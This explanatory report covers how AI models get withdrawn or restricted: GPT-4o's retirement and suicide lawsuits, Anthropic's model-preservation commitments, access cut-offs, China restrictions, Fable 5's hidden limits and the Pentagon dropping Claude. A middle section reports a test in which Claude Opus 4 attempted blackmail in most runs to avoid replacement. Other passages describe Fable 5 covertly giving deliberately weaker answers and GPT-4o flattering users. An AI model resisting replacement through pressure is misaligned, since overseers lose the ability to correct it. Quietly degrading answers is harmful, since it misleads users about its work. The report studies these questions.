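On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after GPT-4o's first removal, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their son had died by suicide in April, aged 16. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he got around its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. They accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too soon, after rushed safety testing.

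These are one side's allegations. A death that follows long conversations with a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, or that another model would have responded better. Still, other evidence suggests a real problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the April 2025 update as endorsing harmful beliefs. OpenAI listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among the concerns raised by that update, and later said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November 2025 a member of its technical staff, who posts as roon, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Nobody has published a rate of harm for GPT-4o's users alongside the rate for its successors' users, and the formula for a withdrawal's benefit requires that comparison.

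OpenAI did not mention safety among its reasons for the retirement, and in the same announcement it promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" from the newer models. But a company defending lawsuits over a model has a motive not to call it dangerous, so the omission is weak evidence that safety played no part. The API dates are better evidence. OpenAI left GPT-4o open to developers for another eleven months, when any of them could have built a companion app on it, so it probably did not think the model unsafe in every use. It may have worried only about ChatGPT, where people in distress were most likely to use the model. If so, the September switching had already dealt with much of the danger, and the February removal covered the conversations it missed.

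Users' affection for GPT-4o is hard to separate from its faults. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The April update shows how this could happen unintentionally. OpenAI trained the model on users' approval, which led it to seek approval, and then treated its popularity in a small trial as a reason to launch it. If flattery harms some users, they may still report being satisfied in a survey, and may be the first to protest when the company removes the model.

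The defenders can fairly answer, though, that people can value a model for good reasons and that an abrupt removal can hurt them too. Some campaigners raised accessibility concerns, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. Among the posts in Wu's collection that made demands, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and answer for its decisions, while 42% called for access to GPT-4o. Dismissing these people as addicts would also make it easy for a company to ignore every complaint about a bad replacement.

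Protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. Protest posts peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model anyway. By then OpenAI had better substitutes and far fewer users to upset. The campaign was also smaller than it looked, since 6,270 accounts wrote all the posts Wu collected. A similar delay would matter more in an emergency. In August 2025 OpenAI gave in within days over a removal it had presented as a product upgrade. A company that had found a serious danger in its model would have to resist the same pressure, perhaps without being able to publish its evidence.

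### Models that act to avoid replacement

Anthropic also worries about how models behave when they face retirement. In May 2025 it published tests of Claude Opus 4 in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to accept replacement or blackmail the engineer. Even when the emails described the replacement as a more capable system with the same values, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

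When it had other options, the model usually tried ethical ones, such as pleading with decision-makers. The test therefore doesn't predict how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. A chatbot that only answers questions has little means of resisting withdrawal, and no output from Fable 5 could have stopped Anthropic's servers from refusing requests on 12 June. An agent with access to email, code and computing power could do more, and if such agents helped to run the systems that switch models off, a tendency to avoid replacement would directly obstruct withdrawal.

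Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, gave this as one reason for changing how the company retires models. It also cited the loss to users who value a particular model, the loss to researchers who want to study old ones and, "most speculatively", the possibility that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will also interview it about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the answers with the weights, but the company doesn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its own retirement. It asked for a standard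 interview procedure and more help for users who would miss a retiring model, and Anthropic then produced a procedure and a support page.

The safety argument is that a model has less reason to resist retirement if it will be stored rather than deleted. Anthropic is also trying to train this resistance away, and regards kinder treatment as a second way to reduce it. This is plausible and cheap, but the announcement cites no test in which a model behaved better after learning of the promise. An easy test would be to repeat the blackmail scenario with a line in the emails saying that the weights will be preserved. The promise might also do little for a model that objects to losing influence over events, since it would have no influence while stored.

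### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full retirement procedure. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of Claude's app and to developers who apply for access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes this decision to the model's honesty and emotional sensitivity, many users' affection for it, and its interest to researchers. Anthropic also said that Opus 3 was the company's most aligned model when it was released.

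In its interview, Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post its weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting but do not edit them. Anthropic concedes that the interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, because the context and the model's trust in the interview and the company can bias its answers.

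Opus 3 was a convenient first model to keep available. It was popular and, in Anthropic's view, unusually well behaved, so keeping it pleased people at little apparent risk. GPT-4o was also popular, but it was the subject of eight lawsuits. Anthropic hasn't promised to keep other models available, and its treatment of Opus 3 doesn't show what it would do with a popular model that it believed was hurting some users.

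### Storing a model without serving it

Keeping old models available seems to make withdrawal harder. Each one needs computing power, monitoring and someone to maintain its safeguards against attacks that improve while the model stays the same. Its remaining users are the people most attached to it, who will object most if the company withdraws it. A company that has told the public and its models that retirement is gentle might also hesitate longer before shutting a model down abruptly.

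Anthropic's general promise is only to store the weights of its models, not to keep the models available to users. It says the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number, so it also has a commercial reason to limit how many it offers. In its documentation, Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models public again.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going further than anything he had seen from other laboratories, but he also wanted practical ways to preserve some access. One reader of the post proposed restarting old models occasionally. Another expected this to bring most of the cost of running them permanently and few of the benefits. Giving access to approved researchers would be a middle course, and Anthropic would know whom to cut off if it later ended that access.

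Storing a model's weights can make withdrawing the model easier, because the company can reverse the decision. The company can also test the retired model for flaws discovered later, which matters while a cloud host is still serving it.

Some of GPT-4o's defenders wanted OpenAI to do more than store the model. In 976 posts, Wu found demands for long-term preservation or independent use, including calls for OpenAI to publish the weights. Once the weights were public, OpenAI would have no way to switch GPT-4o off if the lawsuits' claims proved right.

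By promising to preserve every released model, Anthropic has given up the option of destroying one, which O'Brien and colleagues listed as the most drastic form of shutdown. Anthropic has stated no exception for dangerous models. Someone can steal a stored model, and later management or a government can order the company to put it back into service. For most models, these risks are small compared with the value of being able to study them, but a promise never to delete a model would be hard to defend if it could do catastrophic harm in the wrong hands.

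## Providers that restrict particular customers, countries and uses

A provider that thinks a model is dangerous only when certain people use it can block those people and keep serving everyone else. This is more precise than withdrawing the model and usually costs the provider less, so the provider might do it on weaker evidence.

But the provider then has to know who is using the model, and when people reach it through a reseller such as APIYI, the reseller may be the only one who knows. In June 2026 Anthropic couldn't check even its own users' nationalities, so everyone lost access to Fable 5 because of an order about foreigners.

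Restricting a use is easier than restricting a customer or country in that the provider doesn't need to know who is asking. The provider's servers process every request, so a filter there can block a forbidden subject.

### Windsurf loses one route to Claude

Windsurf is a coding platform that lets its users choose among models from several providers. In early June 2025, shortly after news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic told the company that it was cutting off nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "thinking" version of 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to the statement it issued at the time, Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the notice was less than five days, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access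 to Claude*.

Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the models, but not enough for all its users. It therefore removed direct access for people on free accounts and trials, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to shift some demand to that model. Users, including those on free accounts, could keep using the same Claude models in Windsurf by supplying their own Anthropic key and paying Anthropic directly. This was already the only way to use the newer Claude Sonnet 4 in Windsurf.

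The cut damaged Windsurf's business much more than it disrupted anyone's use of Claude, and it was short-lived. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, and Cognition, not OpenAI, had bought Windsurf.

Anthropic gave commercial reasons for reducing Windsurf's access to Claude 3.x models. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

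OpenAI also decided to withdraw its models from the code editor Cursor after SpaceX bought it. On 29 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Cursor's access would end on 12 November, because it didn't trust SpaceX to honour its terms (OmbuLabs' *When Your AI Provider Says No* (2026)). Cursor had 75 days' notice and already offered models from Anthropic, Google and others. Beam AI, a software vendor, estimated that 95% of Cursor's traffic would be unaffected.

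### What Microsoft went on selling in China

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, but developers there could often reach its API. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed them to say it would block API traffic from places it didn't support, which also included Russia, Iran and North Korea. On 25 June, the day many developers heard the news, Microsoft's official WeChat account published a step-by-step guide to switching to its Azure OpenAI service, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. OpenAI's block began on 9 July.

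Microsoft's offer was easy to misunderstand because Azure in China is a separate cloud, run with a local company called 21Vianet. *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China*, by Liu and Osawa, reports that three of that cloud's customers confirmed they had access to OpenAI's models. But according to OODA Loop, Microsoft said that nothing had changed and that eligible customers in China used models deployed outside the country. Microsoft gave the same answer about Hong Kong, adding that OpenAI "makes its own decisions" (South China Morning Post, *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*).

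Feng reported in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that in October 2024 Microsoft, citing local regulations, ended individual subscribers' access to OpenAI through Azure in mainland China but kept it for businesses. From then on, OpenAI's block and Microsoft's rules together shut out independent developers but still let in some of China's largest technology companies.

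*Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (Ford and Hawkins) reports that by June 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was on track to spend over $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant customers, and Microsoft's AI revenue in China had roughly tripled in the year to June 2025. These figures come partly from unnamed sources and cover more than OpenAI's models, and much of the Chinese companies' spending supports their expansion abroad. All four companies train their own models, so if OpenAI meant the block to stop Chinese rivals from learning from its models' answers, it missed some of the customers best able to do so.

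OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft lets Microsoft set its own policy on selling OpenAI's models in China, so OpenAI couldn't simply overrule it. Microsoft uses automated monitoring to stop customers from building competing products, but doesn't watch Chinese customers more closely than others. OpenAI has complained privately to Microsoft about Chinese companies copying its models through distillation. Lu thinks the two companies' incentives explain the difference, since Microsoft's regional teams had sales quotas to meet in China and OpenAI didn't.

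The disagreement was still going on in November 2026, when The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was negotiating to buy about $500 million more of Azure services, mainly to use OpenAI's models. The same day, a congressional committee on China asked Microsoft for a briefing, and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance at all (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026)).

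O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to require a provider's partners to follow the provider's decisions. Without such a clause, a cloud host can openly keep selling a model to people the provider refuses to serve.

### Anthropic's ownership test

A block based on where requests come from also misses foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025 Anthropic said that companies from China and other unsupported countries were still using Claude, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It worried that these companies' governments could compel them to share data or help intelligence services, wherever they operated.

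Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation controlled through its ownership from an unsupported country. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in one. The ban covers firms controlled from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

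Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Munich, multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36% of the Munich firm. That is below the limit, but the Beijing company controls the Munich firm through the holding company. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how to count such stakes, though its wider rule about control probably bars the Munich firm anyway. A revised policy, in force since 12 November 2026, applies to an organisation if people or organisations in an unsupported region own most of it or control it. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

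The three rules below treat the same users differently.

| User | OpenAI's 2024 block on API traffic | Anthropic's ownership rule | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Beijing company, working in Beijing | Blocked | Barred | Barred |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Open | Barred | Barred |
| A German company with a 30% Chinese shareholder | Open | Open, unless the shareholder controls it | Barred |
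| A Chinese citizen on a work visa, employed by an American firm in Boston | Open | Open | Barred |

Anthropic extends its rule to other companies' customers through contracts. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Anthropic usage policy*, the September 2025 terms cover people who reach Claude through authorised resellers. The November 2026 version covers customers of cloud providers and the end users of other companies' products (ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*). Anthropic's contract for schools, *K12 terms*, for example, incorporates the list of supported regions and requires both the customer and its users to comply with it.

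Such a clause gives Anthropic grounds to cut off a customer who breaks the rule, but someone must still find out who owns the customer. On a cloud platform, the host usually holds the billing details and may be the only company able to ask. Microsoft does not sell Anthropic's models in China, so the restriction works there for openly Chinese customers, but a Munich firm with a Singapore parent would be much harder to identify.

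### Vetted partners for Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company judged them too dangerous for general release, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. From April 2026 it released them only to organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

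When Anthropic limits a model to a list of approved customers, it doesn't have to recognise every dangerous user, because an unknown reseller or a disguised subsidiary has no access until someone approves it. A cloud host can also apply the list. When Mythos 5 came out in June, AWS offered it only to the small group of customers who already had its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview.

However, the list names organisations, and a large bank or software company may have thousands of employees and contractors. Anthropic has to rely on each partner to decide which of these people can use the model. If the White House was right to suspect that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, even limiting access to a short list of carefully chosen partners didn't keep the group out.

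Vetting also gives a lot of power to whoever approves the customers. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the US government's request, and Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*).

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the model to give deliberately weaker answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling users. The restricted subjects included software for training very large models and the design of AI chips.

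Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It lists three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model reads it, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers, and making small changes to the model's weights through extra training. Requests subject to these methods stayed with Fable 5, while requests about cyberattacks or biology went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

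Neither platforms nor administrators could have seen the limits in operation. GitHub's proxy, for example, checks a prompt before forwarding it and the answer when it comes back, but Anthropic would weaken the answer in between. The request would succeed and Fable 5 would answer it, so there would be no error or change of model to record. An administrator can allow or block Fable 5 in a menu, but no setting shows whether its answers have been weakened.

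Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made only average use of the model, at least 30% of their requests would be affected (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI laboratories probably use Fable 5 far more than the average customer, so the affected share of their requests may have been much lower. An engineer at one of these laboratories might have noticed some poor answers and concluded that the model was bad at the subject.

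Secrecy helps a provider stop a dangerous use because people who don't know they have been cut off have no reason to look for a substitute. This keeps *s* in the formula for a withdrawal's benefit close to zero. Anthropic gave a different reason for secrecy, saying that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

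But a hidden safeguard does more damage than an open refusal when it makes a mistake. A medical researcher whose request is refused can use another model, while one who unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer may build on it. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study Alzheimer's disease would find Fable 5 "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part of their work.

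Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, with a reason for the refusal sent to programs that use the API (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). It warned that more harmless requests might be blocked as a result. Some users may still miss the switch, because Cursor, for example, shows answers from Opus 4.8 under Fable 5's name.

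Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

### Leaks and identity checks

Jiang reports in *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs* that Chinese developers kept using OpenAI's models after the July 2024 block, some through third-party providers. Developers who spoke to Lu thought the block changed little because many of them already used intermediaries. These interviews with a few people don't show how many others gave up or switched to a Chinese model. Several Chinese companies were offering free credits to developers who switched.

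More recently, an October 2026 report claimed that two large Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had trained new models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports*, 2026). If that is true, two competitors in a country OpenAI doesn't serve had enough access to one of its best models to copy from it. The article on ByteDance's talks with Microsoft does not say whether ByteDance has done the same.

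Providers have responded partly by asking for identity documents. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking for them from developers who wanted to use its advanced models through the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to open many accounts. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* that a ChatGPT user had posted a screenshot in June 2026 showing a request for an identity document and a live selfie video.

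Anthropic's identity checks took effect on 8 July 2026. The company can ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial scan, which an outside company, Persona, processes. An Anthropic spokesperson said the checks were for a small number of people whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that the checks gave them a way to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)).

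Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new ID checks for Claude won't save Fable 5* reported suspicions that Anthropic wanted to check nationality so that it could restore Fable 5 to Americans. This is unlikely, because Anthropic emailed users about the policy on 10 June, two days before the government's order. The documents wouldn't have been enough either, because foreigners can hold American driving licences, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its owner is a US permanent resident, whom the order allowed to use the model.

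An identity check also covers only the person who shows the document, so if colleagues share an account, the provider has verified only one of them. Anthropic's identity verification policy applies to its free, Pro and Max plans but not to business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). The policy therefore leaves out the customers whose users Anthropic is least likely to know, including companies that build Claude into products for other people.

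Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries that connect users directly to its models, such as AI gateways, to get its approval. They must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. These companies can see the users but also earn money from them, so OpenAI will have to check whether they are actually investigating.

### Safety or competition?

Many of these restrictions also hurt a competitor, and critics of the hidden limits in Fable 5 thought those limits were meant to. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" made it more believable that laboratories had exaggerated AI's dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. He thought this would still advance the technology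 and also concentrate power.

Anthropic defended the limits by arguing that recent models can speed up their own development, and that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. It said the limits would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The danger in the first argument is real, but it applies to Anthropic's own research too. The second argument is weak because a ban on building competing models is itself a commercial rule.

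The ban on Chinese-owned companies is easier to defend as a safety measure, because Anthropic gave up paying customers. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But Anthropic's announcement also warned that these companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American ones. A company might reasonably give up some sales now to protect much larger sales later.

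Outsiders can at least check whether a provider applies its rule to customers who are not rivals, and whether it blocks the other ways restricted customers could reach its models. Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf fails both checks as a safety measure, though Kaplan never called it one. The ownership rule does better on both, because it covers any company under Chinese control, whether or not it develops AI, and Anthropic has extended it to resellers and clouds. Fable 5's limits on AI development are harder to judge, because they apply to anyone who asks about the forbidden subjects, but the people who ask most often are likely to be Anthropic's competitors.

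## Customers that withdraw a model themselves

A customer can refuse a model that its provider is willing to sell. In most companies this takes one settings change, and nobody outside notices. The US government, a much larger customer, began removing Claude from its agencies in February 2026, and the Pentagon was still moving work off it in September.

### The switch for Fable 5 in Copilot

When GitHub added Fable 5 to Copilot in June 2026, individuals on the Pro+ and Max plans could select it without anyone's approval. For companies on the Business and Enterprise plans, the model stayed off unless an administrator enabled a setting that GitHub calls a policy.

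GitHub set up the policy so that an administrator who enables Fable 5 must also let Anthropic store the model's prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps them so that its classifiers can look for harmful use, then deletes them. It does not train models on them. The other Claude models in Copilot run under "zero data retention", which means that Anthropic doesn't store the conversations. Disabling the policy later stops new prompts from reaching Anthropic, but Anthropic may take up to 30 days to delete the old ones.

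Anthropic required prompts to be stored both on its own service and on other companies' platforms. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), this requirement overrode any zero-retention agreement that businesses had already negotiated, and they could not opt out. Anthropic said this was because some attacks are spread over many requests and can be detected only by examining those requests together. Stored prompts could therefore help Anthropic block one abusive customer instead of withdrawing the model from everyone, but the requirement also gave cautious customers a reason to refuse the model.

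Fable 5.1, its successor, arrived in Copilot with the same default and the same storage condition, but large enterprises that qualify can now use both models with zero data retention until the end of 2026. After that they must adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that monitors use automatically but can leave the data in the customer's own storage and under its own encryption keys. GitHub warns that approval doesn't switch the models on, so an administrator still has to enable each policy. The announcement doesn't include Anthropic's reason for relenting. The most likely reason is complaints from large customers, and a small firm would probably not have obtained the same terms by leaving the policy off.

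### What the switch misses

Amazon Bedrock enables new models by default, so an administrator who overlooks one is usually safer in Copilot if GitHub has left that model's policy off. Fable 5 was an exception in practice because Bedrock customers first had to agree to share their data with Anthropic.

Control is more centralized on USAi, the government's own AI platform. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, runs the platform and can remove a provider's models for every agency that uses it. Each agency's administrator is spared the work of removing them, but one official's mistake affects every agency on the platform.

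None of these controls covers an employee's personal account. Someone who can't get Fable 5 at work can subscribe to Claude at home and paste in the same code. Anthropic already stored conversations from consumer subscriptions before it launched Fable 5, so if an employer blocks the model to keep its data away from Anthropic, employees may still send the data there through accounts the employer can't see.

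Models inside purchased software are even harder to block. Suppose a company refuses Fable 5 but buys its customer-support software from a supplier that uses the model. The supplier holds the contract with Anthropic, and the supplier's administrator accepted the storage. The company's own administrator has no control over that route, even though the model reads messages written by the company's customers.

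Forrester points out that a supplier can also add such a model overnight, long after the customer checked the product. The analysts recommend treating suppliers that use Fable 5 as a higher risk and writing duties about AI and data into their contracts. Before buying new security software, a company should require the seller to disclose which models it uses and where the data goes. For important existing suppliers, they suggest asking for a plan covering the next 12 to 24 months. This advice is sensible, but it depends on suppliers knowing what is inside the software they buy, and a promise to disclose changes is of little use if the customer is notified only after its data has been sent.

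### Microsoft's own staff

Microsoft sold Fable 5 to its customers while keeping it from its own employees. On 10 June 2026, the day after the launch, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that the model was missing from the menu in Microsoft's internal versions of Copilot. The other Claude models were still there, because Anthropic didn't retain data from them.

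The report relied on unnamed sources. According to a Reuters summary carried by radio station 97.9 WEVE, Microsoft had told employees that its lawyers were examining the new terms, and it wasn't clear whether they would approve the model. The lawyers were concerned about confidential information and customers' data. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, which might expose Microsoft's secrets to a rival. Microsoft meanwhile pointed staff to its own alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

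As a customer, Microsoft had acted within a day and given up very little, since it could restore the model by putting it back on the menu. It continued to sell Fable 5 through Foundry and Copilot. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, because GitHub had told customers about the storage and they could judge the risk to their own data, but it meant Microsoft's caution protected only Microsoft. Two days later, the government's export order removed the model for everyone, including customers who had been content with the terms.

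### Why the US government dropped Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic allowed uses of these models that its ordinary terms forbid, such as offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

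In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

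The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats don't fit together well, because they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

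Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

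### Hours for a menu, months for a military

Civilian agencies acted quickly, many on the same day. The steps they took, which Lin lists in her order, show how many different controls a large organisation may need. The gaps in the last column result from how each control works.

| Who acted | Step | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended every Anthropic model on USAi | Agencies' own contracts for Claude |
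| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools | Claude reached through another company's servers, and phones outside the network |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel contracts and remove Anthropic as a subcontractor | Models that a supplier hasn't disclosed |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI | Work that nobody knew relied on it |

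The Pentagon needed much longer. In early March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline passed at the start of September, but Vincent (2026) reported on 11 September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department still had classified work to move.

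Parts of the military set their own deadlines for removal. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that this was earlier than the Pentagon's deadline, which suggests that the Pentagon had given itself more time by then. Such a delay is harmless when a customer is changing suppliers over a contract, but it would be alarming if the customer had found that the model was dangerous.

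### How the order reached contractors

The label was supposed to restrict contractors much less than Hegseth had announced. The 2010 law that he first relied on lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. It doesn't cover equipment that a contractor buys for its own incidental use. A shipbuilder might therefore have to remove Claude from the software it supplies for a warship, but under that law it could still use Claude in its payroll department, a distinction that Hegseth's post didn't make.

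Contractors had to guess which version applied. Mayer Brown (2026) advised them in March to check their contracts for supply-chain clauses and to expect instructions from government customers and the main contractors above them. The government, as the customer, instructs the main contractor, which instructs its subcontractors, and to be safe, each of them may remove more than the law requires.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. Anthropic forecast that if the measures stayed in place, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Anthropic had an incentive to forecast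 large losses because it was trying to stop the measures, but the partner's switch was a loss that had already happened.

Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance about products containing work Claude had helped produce. A contractor can disconnect a program from Claude, but any code Claude wrote for it remains. Removing that code could mean rewriting the product, and there may be no record of which parts a model wrote.

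### What continued in the meantime

Hegseth had required Anthropic to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the military kept using a product he called a security risk. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, also kept talking to the company. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, he emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

On 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the label issued under the 2010 law. But the Pentagon had issued a second label under another law, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that one. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. MeriTalk explained that after the two decisions Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts, but other agencies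 could still use Claude, and contractors had to avoid Claude only in their Pentagon work.

The government also wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. In April the White House discussed working with the company on it, and the press reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin's order treats this as evidence that officials never really feared sabotage. They may have decided that a model this good at finding software flaws was worth the risk, but that would still be hard to reconcile with the claim that no measure milder than exclusion would be enough.

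### The clouds kept selling Claude

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have forced each of them to choose between the military and Anthropic. In the first section's invented example, the routes through the cloud host, which carried 60 of the model's 100 units of use, would all have closed. Anthropic also rents much of its computing power from Amazon, so its own app might have shut down too, in which case one customer would have come close to withdrawing Claude from everyone.

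The three clouds kept offering Claude. In June they all launched Fable 5, and Microsoft promoted it to Foundry's customers as a model for autonomous agents. More than two months before the launch, Judge Lin had suspended the boycott order that Hegseth had posted, and in August she ruled that he had no authority to order such a boycott. The clouds' customers therefore kept Claude partly because a court intervened. The result could be different if a future administration had clearer legal authority or a company were easier to intimidate.

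Even the government's own withdrawal did little for safety, as measured by the formula for a withdrawal's benefit. The Pentagon dropped Claude because of the limits Anthropic had put on it, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. If Anthropic was right that current models can't be trusted with autonomous weapons, moving the work to a supplier with fewer limits could increase the harm from each use.

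### Two labels and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because the two labels rest on laws with different procedures for review. The courts then reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | The 2010 law on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
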